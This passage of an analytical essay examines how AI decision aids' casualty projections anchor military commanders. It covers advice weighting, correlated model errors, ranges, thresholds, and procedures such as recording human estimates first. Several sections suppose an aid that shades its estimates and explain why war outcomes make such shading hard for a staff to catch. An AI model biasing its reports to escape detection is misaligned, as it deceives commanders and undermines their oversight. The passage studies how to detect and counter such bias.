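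Those students gave the distant advice less weight, but it still moved their estimates by roughly 17 years, compared with 5 or 6 for the near advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found the same pattern in six experiments. If doubling the shading from 1,500 to 3,000 cut the weight a commander gave the aid's estimate from 0.4 to 0.25, the shift in the commander's own estimate would grow only from 600 to 750, and the share of changed decisions from 12 to 15 percent.

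Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice*, showed that discounting advice can be rational when people know less about the adviser's competence than about their own. This discounting offers less protection against a biased aid when a commander sees its number before forming an estimate.

A rival source can also weaken the aid's influence, unless both have the same bias. In the forecasting game run by Liu and Sinchaisri, the organisation's AI system had a weight of 0.65 when it was the only adviser and 0.37 when there was a second AI. At those weights, shading a number by 1,500 would move an estimate by 975 with one AI and by 555 with two. The weights are imprecise estimates, and the two arrangements used different tasks.

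Distrust of machines also limits what a biased aid could gain. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from a machine. A commander who gave the aid a weight of only 0.2 would change 6 percent of decisions instead of 12. The same distrust would halve what an honest aid could contribute.

### Why war makes shading hard to catch

In principle, a staff can expose shading by comparing reports with outcomes. If an aid's errors have a standard deviation of *σ* and a constant bias of *b*, the number of outcomes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

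*n* = (2.8 × *σ* / *b*)²

A staff would need about 8 outcomes to detect a bias of 1,500 if the standard deviation is also 1,500, and 31 or 32 if the standard deviation is 3,000. Probabilities of success take longer to check. If an aid reports a 70 percent chance of success for operations that really have a 50 percent chance, a staff would need more than 40 results to detect the bias.

Individual strikes are frequent enough to test the aid's estimates for bias. US forces carried out thousands in the first weeks of the war with Iran, though someone would have to establish how many civilians each strike killed. Large assaults are too rare for such a test, and a software update between them could change the aid's bias.

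Staff also can't score projections for operations that never happened, which can make an unbiased aid look biased. Suppose each operation in a series would cause 3,000 casualties, and the commander expects that number. An unbiased but imprecise model's estimate is 1,500 half the time and 4,500 the other half. If the commander gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.4, the commander's final estimates are 2,400 and 3,600. If the commander approves only the operations with the lower estimate, every projection the staff can score is 1,500 too low. An investigator who saw only those results could not distinguish this model from one that always shaded its estimates down by 1,500.

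Shading casualty estimates upward might leave no evidence. Suppose an operation would cause 2,500 casualties, the commander expects 2,500, and the aid reports 5,000. The commander settles on a final estimate of 3,500 and refuses the operation, so there is no outcome to compare with the aid's report. The staff could run the refused plan through another model, but that would only produce a second projection.

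## Ranges, distributions and competing estimates as remedies

A staff that can't check a projection against outcomes can still change how it presents the number. It can add a range, show the probability of exceeding a threshold, include another model's estimate, or replace the number with words. Any of these can give the commander something new to anchor on. Most of the relevant experiments used civilian tasks, but one pair was run on national security officials.

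### A range around the number

Suppose a model's best estimate for an assault is 6,000 casualties, with a 5 percent chance of fewer than 3,000 and a 5 percent chance of more than 12,000. If a briefing slide shows only "3,000 to 12,000", a commander who takes the midpoint gets 7,500, which is 1,500 above the best estimate. A commander who privately expected 2,000 might move to the nearest end of the range, 3,000, though the model gives a 95 percent chance that casualties will be higher.

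Showing the best estimate with the range avoids the first mistake, but it doesn't seem to reduce anchoring. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's survey answers, then saw an adviser's best guess with or without an interval. Participants followed the advice more when it came with an interval in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of those.

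The study of COVID-19 deaths is the closest to a casualty projection. In July 2020, 3,622 people predicted the American death toll on 1 August, then saw a forecast from one of 16 real epidemic models. One version gave a best guess of 146,000 and a 95 percent interval of 140,000 to 158,000. The weight of advice, meaning how far people moved toward the forecast as a share of the gap between it and their first prediction, was 0.52 with an interval and 0.48 without. The extra weight probably improved their predictions, because the models were more accurate than the participants.

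Intervals also made bad advice more persuasive. In a baseball study where the adviser's guesses were random, people chose them over their own guesses 35.4 percent of the time with an interval and 31.1 percent without. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people use an interval to check whether their own estimate is reasonable, and that those whose estimates fall outside it may feel they should defer to the adviser. If so, a narrow interval around a faulty projection could persuade a commander to abandon a good estimate. The participants always saw the adviser's best guess too, so these studies can't show how strongly the ends of a range alone would influence judgment.

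A commander can use a range to judge how much weight to give an estimate. Suppose the commander's own errors have a standard deviation of 3,000 casualties, and a model with unbiased, independent errors projects 20,000. The best weight on the projection is 0.80 if the model's 90 percent interval is 17,500 to 22,500, but only 0.20 if the interval is 10,000 to 30,000.

It is unclear whether people adjust their weights in this way. Gaertig and Simmons found that 75 and 95 percent intervals were equally persuasive, but both intervals seem to have described the same uncertainty at different confidence levels, so participants had no reason to treat them differently. A better test would compare a precise model with an imprecise one.

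### The chance of passing a threshold

A commander often needs to know whether losses will exceed some limit, such as the number of casualties the hospitals can treat. Suppose the hospitals can treat 8,000 casualties and the model's possible totals follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of heavy losses. The staff could show the same projection in three ways.

| What the slide shows | Question it answers |
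|---|---|
| 6,000 casualties | Which total is as likely to prove too low as too high? |
| 90 percent chance of 3,000 to 12,000 | How far from 6,000 could the total plausibly be? |
| 25 percent chance of more than 8,000 | How likely are the hospitals to run out of room? |

The last version is the most useful for the hospital decision. The first might suggest that there are 2,000 spare places, and the second makes the commander guess how much of the range lies above 8,000.

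But the threshold is also a number, and it may pull the commander's own estimate toward it, as a strike's casualty cutoff may. The choice of threshold also affects how worrying the projection looks. The same model gives a 50 percent chance of more than 6,000 casualties and an 11 percent chance of more than 10,000. A staff that wanted the plan approved could report the 11 percent. It is safer to set the threshold before anyone runs the model, and to base it on what the decision depends on, in this case hospital capacity.

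Small errors in the projection can also greatly change the probability. If a biased aid lowered its best estimate from 6,000 to 5,000 and kept the same proportional spread, the chance of exceeding 8,000 would fall from 25 to 13 percent. A commander who accepts risks of up to 15 percent would then approve a plan they would have rejected based on the unbiased estimate.

Showing the whole distribution avoids singling out one threshold. For example, a staff could draw 20 dots along a scale of casualties, each standing for a 5 percent chance. The commander could then see that five dots lie above 8,000 and two above 10,000. However, no format can show uncertainty that the model leaves out, such as the risk of a fortified zone when every run assumed an ordinary position.

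### A second estimate

Another remedy is to show the commander a competing number. People who see both a high and a low anchor tend to give answers in between, so a second estimate can reduce the influence of the first, though whether this makes the answer more accurate depends on the true value.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested an extreme version of competing estimates in their game about running a city. In some rounds, the organisation's AI system gave a recommendation exactly as far from the right answer as the personal assistant's, but on the opposite side. This made people's final forecasts more accurate on average than the system's ordinary recommendation did, but the forecasts still contained errors.

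One likely reason is that people who saw both AI systems still kept about a third of the weight on their own forecasts. Suppose the truth is 5,000 casualties, a commander expects 2,000, the organisation's system projects 3,000 and the assistant projects 7,000. With the weights from an earlier part of the game, the final estimate is

0.35 × 2,000 + 0.37 × 3,000 + 0.28 × 7,000 = 3,770

This is better than 2,000, but the two systems' errors would cancel completely only if the commander gave them equal weight and ignored the private estimate. The researchers could also place the two recommendations on either side of the right answer because they knew it. A staff that invented a low number to offset a suspiciously high one would itself be distorting the evidence.

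People may not look at a second estimate if it takes effort. In ten rounds of the game, participants could see the assistant's number only by typing a code before a deadline. They obtained it in 51 percent of rounds with a four-character code and 25 percent of rounds with a ten-character one. Part of the drop came from failed attempts, and the longer codes always came later in the game. But even with the shortest code, participants didn't try in 46 percent of rounds, and 20 of the 69 never obtained the number. If a planning tool keeps the second model's projection behind a menu, many commanders will probably see only the first.

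### What three models are worth

Suppose *k* models are equally accurate, with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of *σ*, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. The error variance of their average is

*σ*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*

The average of *n* independent models would have an error variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the group is worth:

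*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For three models whose errors correlate at 0.8,

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.15

Adding more models hardly helps. When the correlation *ρ* between the models' errors is 0.8, the effective number of independent models, *n*, cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, or 1.25. If each model's errors have a standard deviation of 1,500 casualties, the errors of the three-model average have a standard deviation of 1,396, compared with 866 if the models were independent. A commander whose own errors have a standard deviation of 3,000 should give the average a weight of 0.82 when combining it with their own estimate, barely more than the 0.80 they should give a single model. Treating the models as independent would raise the weight to 0.92.

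The models' agreement also makes them look more accurate than they are, because errors that all three share don't show up as differences between their projections. The standard deviation among the projections would typically be only 671 (1,500 × √0.2), less than half the standard deviation of each model's error.

This calculation assumes unbiased models. A shared bias is worse because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Spiro found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overestimated the chance that events would happen by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so the average of the three is still 11 points too high. Models can share a leaning without communicating. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) asked language models separately for advice on trades, and they still agreed.

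### How much language models' errors overlap

A correlation of 0.8 is close to the average of 0.77 that Spiro found for forecasts by those older models. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, so three officers who write down their views separately could add more diversity than three models, though not necessarily more accuracy.

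Models' errors overlap less on other tasks, but still a lot. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The first five alone were equivalent to about 2.0. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

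More accurate models don't necessarily make competing estimates more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

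Buying models from different companies may do little to reduce shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, using two methods of reading the models' internal activity. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the second, the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

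The arithmetic explains why the gain was small. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, they both accept

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20 percent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering *p* to 15 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 6.8 percent. A moderately more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared mistakes more than a more independent one.

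Diversity mattered more in a test of newer models' forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering "50 percent" scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two were nearly interchangeable.

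Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other models. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination and scored it on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. They also gave no confidence intervals. Still, a command would do better to measure which models make different errors than to assume that models from different companies do.

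Forecasting models other than language models also have overlapping errors. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average error correlation of about 0.60 among a set of models that forecast COVID-19 cases, which they attribute to similar methods and shared data. Over a longer list of models, the official combined forecast was only 1 percent more accurate than the best single model. Casualty models that take their loss rates from the same few wars are likely to have correlated errors too, but nobody can measure the correlation without a record of outcomes.

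### Averaging, choosing one, or showing the disagreement

Suppose three models project 2,000, 2,400 and 8,000 casualties. Their average is 4,133, the same as for three models that project 4,000, 4,000 and 4,400. A commander who sees only the average cannot tell whether the models nearly agree or one of them projects almost twice that many casualties.

Averaging competing estimates gives the commander a new anchor and hides how much the estimates disagree. It is still a sensible default when the models make different errors and nobody knows which one is best. The combined COVID-19 forecast barely beat the best model, but health officials could not have known in advance which model that would be.

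Choosing one model works better if a reliable record shows which is best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. Kohli's best judge also matched or beat the panel on every test. In both cases the researchers picked the best model using the same questions they scored it on, which exaggerates the benefit of choosing it. With casualty projections there may be no record, and a commander who chooses after seeing the numbers can pick the estimate of 2,000 because it supports the attack.

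Showing all three projections lets the commander ask why one is so different. The projection of 8,000 may come from the only model that includes the enemy's new minefields and should then get most of the weight, or it may be a typing error that should be ignored. Neither an average nor a vote can distinguish these cases.

The benefit of showing competing estimates depends on whether the staff can work out which one is right. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions. That is little reason to show every answer if the questions had four options, because 15 models guessing at random would then include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

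Displaying competing projections can also move the anchor instead of removing it. The first number listed may influence the commander most, and the commander may treat the lowest and highest as the limits of what could happen. If the models are correlated, those limits are too narrow. Listing the assumption behind each number, such as "8,000 if the minefields are complete", would help turn the discussion to whether the minefields are complete.

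### Replacing numbers with words

A staff could describe casualties as "moderate" or success as "likely" instead of showing a number. Some intelligence agencies have preferred to express probabilities in words. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. A common worry is that a number makes a subjective guess look scientific and so encourages officials to act on it.

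Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested this worry on 407 national security officials, most of them serving military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location and that it was "very likely" special forces could then recover them alive. Others read these chances as 65 and 80 percent. All of them rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on scales of one to seven.

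Officials who saw numbers instead of words were, if anything, more cautious. Among the 199 who read only the hostage scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208, who read three scenarios, were also more willing to wait when they saw numbers, but their overall support for acting barely changed.

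One possible reason is that numbers are easier to combine. A 65 percent chance that the hostages are there and an 80 percent chance of then recovering them make a 52 percent chance of success, which is considerably worse than "likely" and "very likely" suggest. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation. Greater caution is also not always better, since hostages may die while officials wait.

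Officials did perform worse with numbers when they made their own estimates. In a second experiment, the officials who had read three scenarios judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and their scores were 14 percent worse. With other scoring methods, the gap was between 6 and 17 percent. There was no clear difference among the better-performing half of the officials, so training might remove the problem.

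Anchoring may have contributed. Friedman and colleagues suggested beforehand that someone who is fairly sure might start from 100 percent and adjust down only to 90 or 95, while a phrase such as "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80 percent. If so, the verbal scale helped by supplying better anchors. But neither experiment compared a high anchor with a low one, so neither can show whether words weaken anchoring.

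Replacing numbers with verbal phrases probably wouldn't prevent anchoring. The officer who writes "heavy casualties" may have chosen the phrase after seeing a projection of 6,000, in which case the projection still influences the commander. The commander must also turn the phrase back into a number to plan hospital beds, and may think of 500 or 5,000. Nobody can then see that the officer and the commander have different numbers in mind, or check later whether "heavy" was right. A commander who doesn't know the projection exists also can't question its assumptions.

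Expressing a probability in words can also leave other numbers in place as anchors. When General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Barack Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success" but did not say how likely success was. His claim about success was too vague to dispute, which left the troop number as a precise figure that could anchor the debate.

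Advisers may benefit less from being vague than they expect. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, earlier experiments by Gaertig and Simmons found that people rated advisers who gave ranges or probabilities at least as highly as those who sounded certain, except when a confident adviser qualified a prediction with "probably". A staff officer who tells a commander there is "a 25 percent chance of more than 8,000" therefore has little reason to fear losing credibility, and the commander can ask where the 25 percent came from.

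## Recording a human estimate first and other changes of procedure

A staff can also have the commander record an estimate before seeing the model's. In the opening case, the commander saw the model's figure of 6,000 before forming any view of the casualties. Under a human-first procedure, the commander would read the plan and the intelligence, then write down an estimate and the main reasons for it. The commander could revise the estimate after seeing the projection, but the staff would keep both versions.

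If the commander wrote 2,000 and changed it to 3,400 after seeing the projection, everyone could see how far the projection had moved the estimate. Recording the commander's reasons would also let the staff compare them with the model's assumptions. For example, the commander might note that "they have had no time to dig in", while the model may have assumed a fortified zone. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that a page break between anchor and estimate made little or no difference, so merely putting the projection on a separate slide would probably not help.

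### Experiments on order

Most experiments on order used medical diagnoses, in which people pick an answer instead of estimating a quantity. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) includes a preregistered study that used numerical estimates. Participants saw an anchor either before or after reading background material, then made an estimate. Those who saw the anchor first moved 51 percent of the way from it to the true value, and those who saw it last moved 68 percent. With an anchor of 6,000 and a true figure of 2,000, the estimates would be 3,960 and 3,280.

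The paper gives this effect's size as *d* = 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, so the exact size is in doubt. The participants also wrote nothing down before they saw the anchor. Still, a staff could copy the better arrangement at no cost by moving the projection to the end of the briefing.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison with experts, in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI tool's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. When the tool flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent. The gap was larger for non-urgent findings (76 and 65 percent) and very small for critical ones (67 and 65 percent).

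Whether the second group's independence was useful depended on the tool. On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, answering first lowered accuracy from 96 to 94 percent when the tool was right and raised it from 62 to 66 percent when the tool was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, answering first pays off when

4*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

or when the tool is wrong more than a third of the time. With 19 radiologists, that threshold is very rough. But it explains why an order that reduces anchoring may not improve decisions overall.

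Larger studies have found much the same. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some decided alone first, then again with an AI system's answer. Others decided with the answer first, then again with it hidden. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for either the public or the doctors.

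Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only on images that the AI system got right. Showing the system's answer first raised their share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not significant after statistical adjustments. Among doctors who saw explanations written by a language model, the share rose by 19 points. But the study divided its doctors among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so this rise represents roughly four people. Working alone, the doctors put the right diagnosis first only 11.5 percent of the time. Even without the system's influence, most would have missed the two or three images it got wrong, so the measure also overstates how many were deferring.

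The claim that order matters almost as much as expertise is stronger than the numbers support. It appears in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The results of one trial somewhat favored showing people the machine's opinion first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 doctors written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the model's opinion first and 82 percent when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the model, they scored 75 percent. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw its opinion first did 8.9 points better, a statistically significant difference. The model working alone had the highest average score, so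 doctors had good reason to let it influence them.

*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a commander's task, a repeated forecasting exercise that varies the order and warnings about the system's accuracy. The experiment has been designed but has no results yet.

The case for recording a human estimate first is therefore strongest when the machine's accuracy is poor or unknown. This is truer of most casualty models than of the diagnostic tools in these experiments.

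### When the written estimate becomes the anchor

People who have committed to an answer may barely use the machine's. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the tool's assessment, and only about 5 percent of those where the tool disagreed with them. The tool was right 94 percent of the time and they were right 90 percent, so they lost some accuracy by keeping their answers. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

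Other experiments show similar neglect, though they did not test whether the order of the estimates mattered. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions about long texts and found that people seemed to override good suggestions because they had formed a strong opinion on first reading. Suggestions helped when they were easy to check. A commander who has already written down 2,000 is more likely to reconsider if the slide reads "6,000, mostly from the minefields on the eastern approach" than if it reads only "6,000".

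Confidence may add to the problem. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates later relied less on the AI system's. This is only a correlation, and some of the pathologists' confidence may have been justified. A commander might find it easier to abandon a first estimate that nobody else has seen, so the staff could keep it sealed until the decision is made.

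A staff could also combine the two estimates by formula instead of relying on the commander to revise. In the earlier example with an unbiased machine, a plain average would have a typical error of 1,677, compared with 2,019 for a commander who moved 35 percent of the way to the machine's number. The staff would not need to know which estimate was better. The commander could still depart from the average, but would have to give a reason not reflected in either estimate.

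Planners should also keep their own estimates out of the model's prompt, because the model can repeat a planner's guess in what looks like an independent estimate. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases for overlap between the doctor's three initial diagnoses and the model's list. All three appeared on the list in 3 percent of cases when the model produced it before receiving the doctor's answers, and in 48 percent when the model received the answers first. The answers sometimes influenced the model even though it had been instructed to disregard them.

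### Arguing against the number

Once the commander has seen the projection, it is too late for a human-first estimate. One alternative is to consider the opposite by listing reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it.

Thinking of objections to an anchor is meant to bring to mind the facts that, according to selective accessibility, the anchor makes harder to recall. The second study found that the effects of the anchor and the exercise added together. If a slide showing 6,000 raised a commander's estimate by 1,400 and thinking of objections lowered it by 600, the estimate would still be 800 too high. The exercise could help even if selective accessibility is wrong.

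A harder problem is that arguing against a number weakens its influence even when the number is good. Suppose the exercise cuts the weight a commander gives the model's projection from 0.80 to 0.50. For the two machines in the earlier table, the typical error changes as follows.

| Machine | Typical error at a weight of 0.80 | Typical error at a weight of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1,342 | 1,677 |
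| Biased by 4,000 | 3,470 | 2,610 |

The exercise helps more when the machine is bad than it hurts when the machine is sound, but most projections may come from sound machines. It would be safer to ask for reasons why casualties could be higher than 6,000 as well as lower.

General warnings look weaker, since they made no detectable difference in Röseler and colleagues' 2024 replications. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports smaller or null anchoring effects in studies with debiasing interventions, and debiasing also reduced anchoring in the experiment on moderators.

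These results may differ because some instructions tell people what to do, while others only warn them. The instruction about the age of reports that Wickens and colleagues added to their intelligence task told people what to do, and it partly worked. By analogy, "two enemy brigades have left since the model ran" should help more than "beware of anchoring", though nobody has compared the two.

### Five procedures for a staff

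The remedies described so far have all been tested in experiments, mostly civilian ones. The five below are proposals, and no known study has tested any of them on machine-generated military projections, although some civilian evidence is relevant to source labels.

A blind cell is a group of two or three officers who estimate casualties from the plan and the intelligence without seeing the machine's figure. If the cell expects 2,500 and the model projects 6,000, the staff can look for the cause of the gap, which might never have appeared if everyone had started from 6,000. The cell must also not see figures derived from the projection. An officer who sees a requirement for 1,800 hospital beds, for example, could infer that the model projected roughly 10,000 casualties.

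In Delphi-style rounds, which hide rank, each officer sends an estimate and reasons to a coordinator, who circulates them without names, and everyone then revises in private. Suppose five officers answer 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 8,000. In a meeting, the others might move toward the 8,000 out of deference if a general announced it, but ignore it if a captain did, even if only the captain knew about a new minefield. Without names, they have to judge the figure by the reasons given for it. The first round's median can become an anchor for the second, so the coordinator should keep the original answers. The coordinator should also leave the machine's projection out of the first round.

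When the plan changes, the staff could make a fresh estimate instead of adjusting the old one. Suppose the old projection was 8,000 and the right figure for the new plan is 3,000. Officers who give the old figure a weight of 0.35 will arrive at 4,750, while officers who never saw it should arrive at about 3,000. Bang's objection to starting every threat assessment from scratch applies here too, because old estimates contain real information and staffs are short of time. A reasonable compromise is for the staff to agree beforehand which changes require a fresh estimate, such as a new line of attack or a large revision of enemy strength, and then compare the fresh estimate with the old one.

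Every number would have a source label, such as "10,000 casualties, casualty model, run Monday, assumes a fortified zone" or "1,800 beds, calculated from the 10,000". The labels would mainly help an officer find and recalculate every figure that depends on a bad projection, and notice when two figures that agree have the same source. They may not change how much people trust a number. Data discussed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggest that people respond much the same way to identical advice labelled as human or AI, whereas Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice.

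Scoring means comparing past estimates with what happened. It works much better if the staff has kept the first human estimate as well as the final one. Here is an invented record of an artillery officer's forecasts of daily ammunition use, in shells.

| Day | Officer's first estimate | Machine's estimate | Officer's final estimate | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
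| 2 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 950 |
| 3 | 700 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Average error | 300 | 75 | 220 | – |

The officer improved on the first estimates but moved only 20 to 25 percent of the way toward the machine's, which were four times as accurate. A reviewer who saw only the final column could not tell whether the officer was ignoring the machine or copying its errors. Four days are far too few to judge either the officer or the machine.

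### What institutions recommend

Published advice for commanders deals more with who may use a decision aid than with when commanders should see its numbers. CSET recommends setting criteria for when and where units may use a system, training and qualifying its operators, recertifying units regularly, appointing an officer responsible for AI, and documenting incidents and harms. None of these measures requires a commander to write down an estimate before seeing the system's.

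The recommendation closest to scoring is that units share performance metrics with data scientists and testers as part of recertification. Incident records would help less with anchoring, because people report a strike on the wrong building but not a commander's estimate that was 1,400 too high. The recommended qualification exams could partly make up for this by including the test described earlier, in which officers see randomly varied projections.

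Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, come closer to changing the procedure. They describe a European Leadership Network workshop where groups worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the third round, the software flagged points where bias might enter before the group began to deliberate. Participants thought decision-makers would embrace AI output that fitted their views and dismiss output that didn't. Pogrebna and Paul conclude that decision environments should expose bias rather than conceal it. Their evidence is participants' reflections rather than measured effects, and since every group did the rounds in the same order, practice could also explain any improvement.

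Xu and colleagues recommend the human-first order outright for doctors and call their findings "clear evidence" for it. That is too strong, because final accuracy was equal in both orders. A better argument for a military staff is that the procedure produces a record, which commands need anyway to learn how far to trust a model.

### With minutes or seconds to decide

Writing down one number takes little time. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in how long the two groups of radiologists took, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added about a minute to cases that took more than ten. The drawback is greater under time pressure. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people solve logic puzzles about treating sick aliens, half of them against a clock.

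| Under time pressure | AI advice before answering | AI advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on wrong advice | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle | 41 | 55 |

At those speeds, people who saw the advice first would get about 22 puzzles right in twenty minutes, compared with 17 for those who answered first. An officer screening hundreds of routine reports might reasonably look at the machine's estimate first. For a single decision that could kill many people, it is worth spending an extra 14 seconds to reduce overreliance.

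The benefit also varied with the difficulty of the puzzle and with the person. Among people prone to overreliance, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent but made little difference on easy ones. This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds up, a rushed staff should save the human-first step for difficult cases.

The procedure can also fail when time is short. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others in which people usually relied less on an AI system's input when they had less time to revise their answers after seeing it. A commander who has 30 seconds and spends 25 of them on a first estimate may keep it, however good the machine's estimate is.

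Blind cells and Delphi rounds need hours, so they suit campaign plans but not strikes. Software can attach source labels without delaying a strike, and scoring causes no delay because it happens afterwards. Officers can also record some estimates before the machine's arrive. Before a night of expected strikes, for example, they could study the likely target areas and write down how many civilians they would expect to find in each at different hours.
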